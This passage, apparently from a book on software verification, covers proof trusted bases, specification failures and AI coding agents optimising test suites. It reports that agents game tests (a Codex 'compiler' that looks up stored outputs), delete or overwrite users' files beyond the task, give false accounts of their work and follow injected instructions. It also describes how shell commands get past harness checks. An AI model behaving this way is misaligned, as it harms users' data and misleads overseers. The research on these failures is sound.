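where *m* is a message, *d* is the secret key and *N* is a public number. ("mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*.) A standard method goes through the binary digits of *d*. It squares a running value for every digit, and when the digit is 1 it also multiplies by *m*. The result is correct for every message and key, so the program meets a strong contract. But each 1 in the key costs an extra multiplication, and the total time depends on how many there are. The time for each multiplication also varies slightly with the numbers involved. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker who times many messages can use these variations to work out the key digit by digit.

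Programmers defend against timing attacks by writing code that performs the same operations whatever the key is. An ordinary compiler can undo this defence by replacing the code with a faster version that gives the same result. A proof that the result is correct doesn't cover timing, so Philipp's project had to check timing separately.

Simpler timing leaks still turn up in widely used programs. WeeChat's *Security vulnerabilities in version 3.8*, a list of advisories for a chat program, includes a 2026 entry for a password comparison whose running time depended on the data. The flaw has a severity score of 7.4 out of 10 and affected versions from 0.3.4 to 4.9.0. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. The comparison could therefore give the right answer every time and still leak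 information about the password. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but an attacker who could measure the delay perfectly would need at most 208 guesses, 26 for each position. Real measurements are noisy and require many repetitions.

### Code outside the proof

A proof about a program depends on the compiler, hardware, proof checker and runtime working correctly. These form the proof's trusted base. The runtime is the code that provides a program with basic services such as memory. Large programs often have unproved parts too. A test of lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, found one fault in the runtime and one in an unproved part.

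AI agents had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved theorems about the result. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides from the system's chief architect, presented this in March with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems states that, for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

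de Moura's slides from May describe the achievement more precisely as "round-trip correctness".

This theorem would also hold for a compressor that copied its input without shrinking it. The agents proved other theorems about the compression method, so that objection doesn't apply to lean-zip. But the round-trip theorem applies only to files made by lean-zip's own compressor. People also open files from strangers, some of which are damaged or malicious.

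kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a blogger tried such files in April 2026. The method was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent running the test would not assume the code was free of bugs. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers and memory-checking tools found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code.

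They did find that a ZIP file of 156 bytes could crash the program. A ZIP file's header lists the size of the compressed data, and this one listed several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The archive parser, the part that reads these headers, tried to allocate that much memory without checking that figure against the size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorem about the parser. The ordinary unzip program compares the two sizes and rejects the file.

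The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. It keeps sizes as 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file header claims the largest possible size, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which the runtime stores as 23. It reserves about 23 bytes, then allows the program to read as much of the file as it can into that space. The data overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and attackers can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program. Every version of Lean up to then had the fault. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that reports an out-of-memory error instead.

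A size check in the parser would have stopped both files, but the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs. The proofs about compression were valid, but they didn't cover the parser and they assumed that the runtime was correct.

The test is also evidence for proof where the agents applied it, because compression libraries written in C have had memory faults for decades. However, the result is partly due to the Lean programming language, which prevents many memory errors even in code without theorems. The unproved parser had no memory fault of its own either. Fuzzing also mostly detects crashes and memory errors, so it could have missed a wrong output that caused neither.

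In 2011, researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs did. They reported 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and the researchers found no bugs there. Its bugs were in the unverified front end, according to kirancodes.me. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case where the newest version of CompCert generated wrong code.

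Monniaux and Boulmé found the same pattern a decade later. None of the known problems was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands the instructions and prints them as text. In a variant of CompCert for one processor, that stage printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. A memory-copying instruction produced wrong code on four processor families without any warning. Monniaux and Boulmé blame tedious work and a lack of systematic tests, and they suggest checking CompCert's description of each processor against the real processor. They add that researchers give much attention to other parts of the trusted base, where no bugs have appeared.

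CompCert's proof also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, so in theory the compiler could remove a programmer's check for running out of memory and still be correct according to the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no case in which it does so.

They consider it very unlikely that someone would run into a bug in the proof checker by accident and believe a false theorem without noticing. That is reasonable for engineers who want their theorems to be true, but it is less reassuring when someone is looking for anything the checker will accept. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the small core that checks every proof. Either could let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

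The second bug did affect Lean's kernel. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of how Ramana Kumar used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof only because of the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report with a smaller example. A separately written checker did not have the same bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in that checker. A second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs a fault in each.

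### False beliefs about the world

Even if the program, the compiler and the checker are all correct, the argument W, S ⊢ R protects people only when W is true. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. To stop on a runway, an airliner uses its wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise and press the aircraft down onto its wheels. Using reverse thrust or ground spoilers in flight could cause a crash, so the software has to recognise when the aircraft has landed. In simplified form:

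- R: reverse thrust and ground spoilers work as soon as the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air.
- S: the software allows reverse thrust when both main landing legs are under load. It raises the spoilers under the same condition, or when the wheels are turning fast enough.
- W: an aircraft on the runway puts its weight on both legs, and its wheels turn.

The crew had received a warning about the wind and were flying faster than usual, with one wing low to counter a crosswind. By then the wind had shifted and was coming from behind. The right leg touched down first, and its wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough to meet the software's threshold. The left leg touched down nine seconds later. The spoilers and reverse thrust started to work only then, when too little runway was left. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

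The software did what its specification required, but W was false for those nine seconds. The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and listed the design features that limited the use of the brakes as a further influence. Allowing reverse thrust sooner would not have been a simple repair, since a looser condition makes the software more likely to detect a landing while the aircraft is still in flight. But the false assumption was foreseeable, because pilots and engineers already knew that wheels can slide on a wet runway and that one leg often touches first in a crosswind.

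Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, disappeared while descending to Mars on 3 December 1999. It was supposed to fire its engines until a sensor in one of its legs detected the ground, then switch them off immediately to avoid tipping over. It sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be sure what went wrong. In March 2000, the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory identified premature engine shutdown as the most probable cause.

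The software relied on the sensors signalling contact only when the lander touched the ground. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and tests showed that the jolt could produce a brief false signal. As specified, the software did not act on the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the surface, but it had stored the earlier signal. At 40 metres it would have read the stored value and switched off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the planned speed.

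The project's engineers knew about the false signals and had a requirement that the software ignore them. But according to the board, the requirement did not specifically describe the signals, and the software designers did not properly account for them. Testing could also have revealed the problem. In an early test of the legs, a wiring error kept the sensors from working properly. After fixing the wiring, the engineers repeated the landing part of the test but not the unfolding of the legs.

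Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that such cases are typical. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and earlier work, Leveson holds that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The requirements usually rest on wrong assumptions about how the controlled system operates, or leave out conditions that nobody planned for. Much of the evidence comes from detailed accident investigations, including investigations of several spacecraft losses.

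Two surveys support the claim. Robyn Lutz (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related ones came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. *Out of Control*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classified 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by their main cause. It attributed 15 to the specification, 5 to design and implementation, and 14 to installation, operation, maintenance or later changes. But the sample is small, and not all of the incidents involved software.

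Coding errors sometimes kill people. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and found that programming errors contributed to some of the overdoses. They also criticised the machine's makers for relying on software where earlier models had hardware safeguards. The cause of a failure can also be hard to classify. Mars Polar Lander's failure could be described as a vague requirement, a false assumption, or a program that should have cleared an old value before using it.

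The samples also come mostly from industries that test their code heavily. If testing removes most coding errors before a spacecraft flies, requirements errors will cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Proving aerospace code correct would still leave many of the known causes of accidents in place. The proportions may be different in ordinary software, where attackers often exploit simple memory errors that a proof could rule out.

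## What happens when a fixed test suite becomes the target

Most software has tests instead of a proof. Programmers now often give those tests to an AI agent, which edits its program and reruns the tests until they all pass. The pass rate is then a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the programmers intended, and the agent works to raise it.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's attempts at a task are right, meaning that they do what people wanted. Suppose also that every right attempt passes the tests, and that a wrong attempt passes with probability *q*. Then the share of passing attempts that are right is

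*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its attempts right, and the tests pass every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 200 right ones pass along with 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 83% of the passing attempts are right. On a harder task, the agent might get only 1% of its attempts right. The same tests would then pass 10 right attempts and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the passing attempts would be right. If the agent gets 20% of its attempts right but half of the wrong ones pass, 33% of the passing attempts are right.

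Repeated attempts do not change these figures, but they make it rare for an agent to finish without a pass. In the second case, each attempt has about a 6% chance of passing, so an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 95% chance of passing at least once. Someone who receives only the first passing attempt will get a passing result on almost every task of this kind, but about five in six of those results will be wrong.

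Feedback has a different effect, because each attempt builds on the last. Suppose a sorting program fails a test that feeds in 3, 1, 2. The agent may fix the fault, or it may add a line that returns 1, 2, 3 for that input, which makes the test pass but leaves the program as wrong as before on every other list. If the agent does this for each failing test, the wrong program is certain to pass, so *q* is 1 and a pass provides no evidence. Feedback can therefore raise both *p* and *q*, and only experiments can show which rises more.

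### Why the damage falls on what the tests leave out

A wrong program could go wrong anywhere, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect damage to the things that the proxy doesn't count. In their model, people care about *L* quantities, but the proxy counts only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The main assumptions are these:

- The true value rises whenever any of the *L* quantities rises, and the proxy rises whenever any of its *J* quantities does.
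- The quantities share limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- Each quantity has a floor, a level below which it cannot go.
- The proxy never changes, and the agent raises it as far as the limits allow.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every quantity the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

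Suppose a server has 10 units of processor capacity and uses *a* units to answer requests and *b* to scan for intruders. The true value of its work is √*a* + √*b*, but the tests measure only how fast it answers, so the proxy counts only *a*.

| State | *a* | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Agent has used the idle capacity | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Agent has switched off the scanning | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

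At first the agent speeds up the answers by using the six idle units, and the true value rises. Once *a* reaches 8, the agent can raise *a* further only by taking capacity from the scanning, and the true value starts to fall. The proxy rises the whole time, so someone who watched only the test results would see steady progress.

The server is still better off than at the start, because *b* cannot fall below zero. The loss can be much larger if the agent can free more capacity by disabling existing protections, and each unit of *b* below zero lowers the true value by one. If *b* can fall to −6, then *a* rises to 16 and the true value is 4 − 6 = −2. If *b* can fall to −90, the true value is 10 − 90 = −80.

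Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every *u*, the possible states with a true value of at least *u* must form a compact set when the floors are ignored.) Then, however low a level of true value we pick, the agent will end up at or below it if the floor of even one omitted quantity is low enough. This holds whichever *J* quantities the proxy counts and however the agent optimises.

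Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimizes the proxy, the true value rises for a while and then falls. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of these quantities.

A test suite fits this model imperfectly, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If the server passes every speed test when *a* is 8, the agent has no reason to take anything from the scanning. If the last tests pass only when *a* is 10, it does. The trade-off therefore matters most when the tests are hard to pass with the time, memory or effort available.

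Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave every omitted quantity unchanged, which amounts to a frame condition on the world. The server would then stop at a true value of 4.24. But they acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The second remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Once *a* has reached 8, they could make *b* the target instead, and the true value would rise to its maximum of 4.47, when both are at 5. This requires an agent that never lowers one quantity without using the freed resources for another. Without that assumption, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch the agent off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. An agent that rewrites a program hundreds of times between two human reviews may be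 too fast.

### Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds, which can occur together.

A regressional effect occurs because an imperfect proxy mixes the goal with noise, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, selecting attempts that pass the tests also selects some wrong ones, as in the calculation above.

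An extremal effect occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the usual relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Similarly, a test suite might reliably separate good programs from bad ones when people write them, because people rarely write a program that only recognises the test inputs, but fail to do so when programs are optimised to pass it.

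In a causal effect, someone's action breaks the link between the score and the goal. A teacher who changes students' marks raises their scores without teaching them anything, and an agent that edits the tests raises its score without improving its work. An adversarial effect requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

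Optimising a proxy too hard may be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are. Harm is more likely when the distribution of discrepancies has a long tail. For software, this suggests that a few disastrous programs that pass the tests can matter more than many slightly faulty ones.

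### Repair tools that overfitted their tests

Automated program repair provided evidence of this problem years before language models could write whole programs. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which the program fails, and searches for a change that makes it pass them all. One tool, GenProg, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, then recombines the versions that pass more tests. Another, TrpAutoRepair, tries single random edits. In most earlier evaluations, researchers had judged the repairs with the same tests that the tools used to find them.

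*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a 2015 paper by Smith, Barr and colleagues, instead used held-out tests, which check the same task but are hidden from whoever does the work. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' programming course. Each program had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. They let a tool repair a program using one suite and judged the result with the other.

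The repairs often passed the tests the tools were given but failed the held-out tests, which the researchers call overfitting. Overall, the tools were unlikely to increase the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something. More thorough tests produced better repairs, as did tests that people wrote from the requirements. Trimming each repair to its smallest working form made no difference.

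The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the students. Students' grades depended on how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed. The grading system reported that number after each submission but kept the tests hidden. So a score alone may give enough feedback to overfit to hidden tests. The students may instead have made honest mistakes that the instructor's tests happened to miss. Either way, developers who keep checking their work against a held-out suite are beginning to use it as a target.

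Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined patches that earlier papers had reported for three automatic repair tools, GenProg, AE and RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair). Because of errors in the earlier experiments, most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect and only deleted some of the program's functionality.

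Deleting faulty code can pass the whole test suite when one test exposes the fault and no test checks what else the code did. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the untested functionality is an omitted quantity, and the tool has reduced it to its minimum. The tools also gained little from the size of their search. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that searched a simpler set of changes, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three tools.

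### Agents that build whole systems

Repair tools could only rearrange the code they were given, whereas current agents write large programs from scratch. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 such tasks. They ranged in size from a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

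For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. A second, held-out set tests the features in combination. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and the reference solution passes both sets.

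The researchers define the gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. They ran the agents about 2,000 times, with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models. Nearly all the agents had visible pass rates close to 100%, but held-out pass rates were much lower and varied widely. Claude Code, which ran on Opus 4.6, had a gap of about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised the search for a solution. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

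The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. These figures are a reason to distrust a perfect test report on a large program, but they can't predict the gap for any particular program.

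The gap persisted throughout the runs, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the agents kept searching. The trend was clearer in an earlier experiment by the same team, appended to the paper, in which agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26 points higher on the visible score than on the hidden one, and after 100 steps, 58 points higher.

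Some of that difference may have a harmless explanation, because a small program can become faster without noticeably speeding up the training around it. But the trend fits the earlier calculation, with *q* rising faster than *p* as the agents get more feedback.

The team also had the agents review their own work for signs that they were exploiting the score. When the agents did this after every improvement in the visible score, the share of results with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks.

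### Inability or gaming

Zhao and colleagues call their gap "reward hacking", a term for raising a score without achieving its purpose. But an agent may also fail the held-out tests because it cannot build the program. Those tests are harder because each combines several features, and a fault in any one of them can fail the test. Suppose an agent honestly tries to build every feature, and each one works in 90% of the situations that the visible tests miss. If the faults are independent, a held-out test that combines four features will pass 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time, which produces a gap of 34 points without any gaming.

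Inability cannot explain every case. In the C compiler task, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table. Its "compiler", about 2,900 lines long, looked up each program it received in the table and generated code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But AIDE, the search program the agent was working under, ranks versions by their score on the fixed set of visible tests, so it selected the table over the more useful compiler.

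However, when the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues accept that this failure was not deliberate, although it counts as reward hacking under their definition.

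They also ran an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and measured the gap again with the same held-out tests. The gap should shrink if the agents had been able to combine features but had no incentive to. It fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Inability is the more likely explanation for the tasks where the gap didn't shrink, and it would also explain why weaker models have larger gaps.

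The SpecBench gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. More visible tests can help when the agent lacks an incentive, but when it lacks the ability, the remedy is a simpler task or a better model.

A test suite can also omit a whole kind of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, 186,000 lines long, under continuous human supervision. The target was the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs that developers use to test compilers, and the compiler passes all of them. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

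Almost all of the gap came from tests that feed the compiler invalid programs. One program passes three arguments to a function that takes two, and another declares the same variable twice. A compiler should reject these programs, but this one accepted them, so a programmer who made such a mistake would get no warning. Rejecting invalid programs is a core part of the C language specification, but the torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly.

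The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, and this compiler's developers had already used them. If the compiler passes all 150, its pass rate on the other 149 is about 66%.

### Patches that maintainers would not accept

Held-out tests can still check only what somebody thought to test. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which people judged the work instead. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The agents wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported in Python projects, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch.

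Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 points below their test scores. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

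Not all of the rejected patches were faulty. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had passed the tests even though they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. In other cases the maintainers objected to code quality, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch may work perfectly for users, although untidy code can make later changes harder. The 24-point difference includes rejections for all of these reasons, so it is not the share of patches with broken code.

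The maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting passing patches also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not fix the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

METR does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually can, and better instructions might have prevented many of the objections. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR also found weak evidence that the difference was growing over time,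 but the trend was less than half as large, and not statistically significant, when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

Agents on SWE-bench Verified never see the tests, so the study also doesn't measure what happens when an agent works towards a test suite. The faulty patches passed without the agents getting any feedback from the tests, so tests from real projects can have a substantial *q* before an agent starts to optimise against them.

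### Tests that reject correct work

The formula for the value of a pass assumed that every right attempt passes. If a right attempt passes only with probability *r*, the share of passing attempts that are right becomes

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If 20% of attempts are right (*p* = 0.2) and 5% of wrong attempts pass (*q* = 0.05), tests that reject half of the right attempts lower the share of passing attempts that are right from 83% to 71%. So tests that are too strict can make a pass less reliable, as well as making an agent look worse than it is.

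The benchmark that METR used has this fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one, users wanted a diagram tool to show the types written in their code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the problem description doesn't mention that name. A patch that produces the right diagrams but gives the function a different name fails before any tests run.

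In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One description reported that a mathematical function missed a solution in a particular case. The original human patch had fixed that problem and two others in the function that the description left out, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed only the reported problem and failed the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, which naturally include many with unfair tests. Still, it amounts to at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. That sample is small, and METR did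 not choose it for difficulty. OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests, but its examples are public, so anyone can check them.

Models can also pass unfair tests by remembering the answer. The problems and their solutions were on the internet before developers trained the models, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model without that memory could write a good patch and still fail, so passing a task like this is partly evidence that the model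 has seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

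Many of them rejected correct patches because of the same faults as before, either tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out something the tests required. Others accepted incomplete patches because their tests checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this second fault as the most common problem for 9.4% of the whole benchmark, whereas the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

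OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It attributes the benchmark's problems partly to where the tests came from. Programmers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, so they had no need to make the tests accept every correct solution or to put everything they had agreed on into the description. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing AI models.

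## Agents that finish the task and change something else

The tests in SpecBench check the program that an agent wrote, but not what else the agent changed on the computer. Such changes hardly matter in a sealed test environment that researchers delete afterwards, but on someone's own computer they can matter more than the program.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the disk fills up while it works. The agent deletes a folder of large files to make room, fixes the bug and reports that all the tests pass. The report is true, because no test checks whether the folder still exists, but the folder held the only copy of the developer's photographs. In Dafny, a frame condition could rule out the equivalent change to memory. A request in plain English rarely includes a frame condition, and no verifier checks the agent's commands against the request.

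An agent usually has the same access to files as the person who started it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the harness, the program that runs the agent's commands, tries to limit what the agent does with that access. The harness has built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it can check each file's location before allowing a change. But agents also use a shell, which can run any command on the computer, and most harnesses check shell commands by comparing their text with a list of patterns. A rule against the delete command "rm" doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. A harmless-looking command to build a program can also run a script, hidden in somebody else's code, that copies the user's passwords.

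Harnesses can instead require the user to approve each command. Users get tired of these requests, and many approve everything or switch on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run commands without approval. Even a careful user sees only the command, which may not show what it will change.

### What agents did to people's files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI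 agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row excludes reports that lacked the relevant information, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did the agent react? | Continued as if nothing had happened 68%, acknowledged the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
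| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. One agent tried to fix a missing file in a set of programming tools and removed the whole set. Another corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens.

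These figures don't show how often agents cause harm, because the researchers looked for reports of misuse and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The mix of harms in the collection is probably also unrepresentative. People can report only what they notice, and the cases users never noticed came from security researchers, so the 83% figure likely overstates how often users notice at once. The 40% figure for permanent loss may also be too high, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it.

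Not all of these harms were unspecified. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the harness had shortened the record of a long session and the instruction was no longer available to the model. In 21 reports, the agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page. The cases closest to the deleted photographs are among the 50 in which the model understood the task but went beyond the task's scope. For example, when one user asked for a file in a project, the agent searched the entire home directory.

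A rule against touching anything outside the project would prevent some of this harm, but it would also interfere with ordinary work, because package managers write to shared folders, programs read personal settings, and many people work across several directories. Sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach, blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests and building programs, and repeated requests to bypass them led users to switch them off. Sandboxes also do not protect the project's own files.

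### Harm to the user and to other people

Agents can affect more than files. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at how agents depart from the wishes of the people who delegate work to them. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find 4,367 that described such a failure. They did not count complaints that an agent couldn't solve a problem. Their taxonomy has 23 categories, including exceeding the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and using up time and money without making progress.

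Mittal and colleagues also don't treat the posts as evidence of how common each failure is. They asked 73 experienced users how severe and how noticeable different failure scenarios would be, and the users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. A wiped drive is hard to miss, but a false report or a leaked password may leave no visible sign, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 83% in the filesystem study.

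People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. But someone who had experienced the failure without noticing would have said it had never happened to them, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

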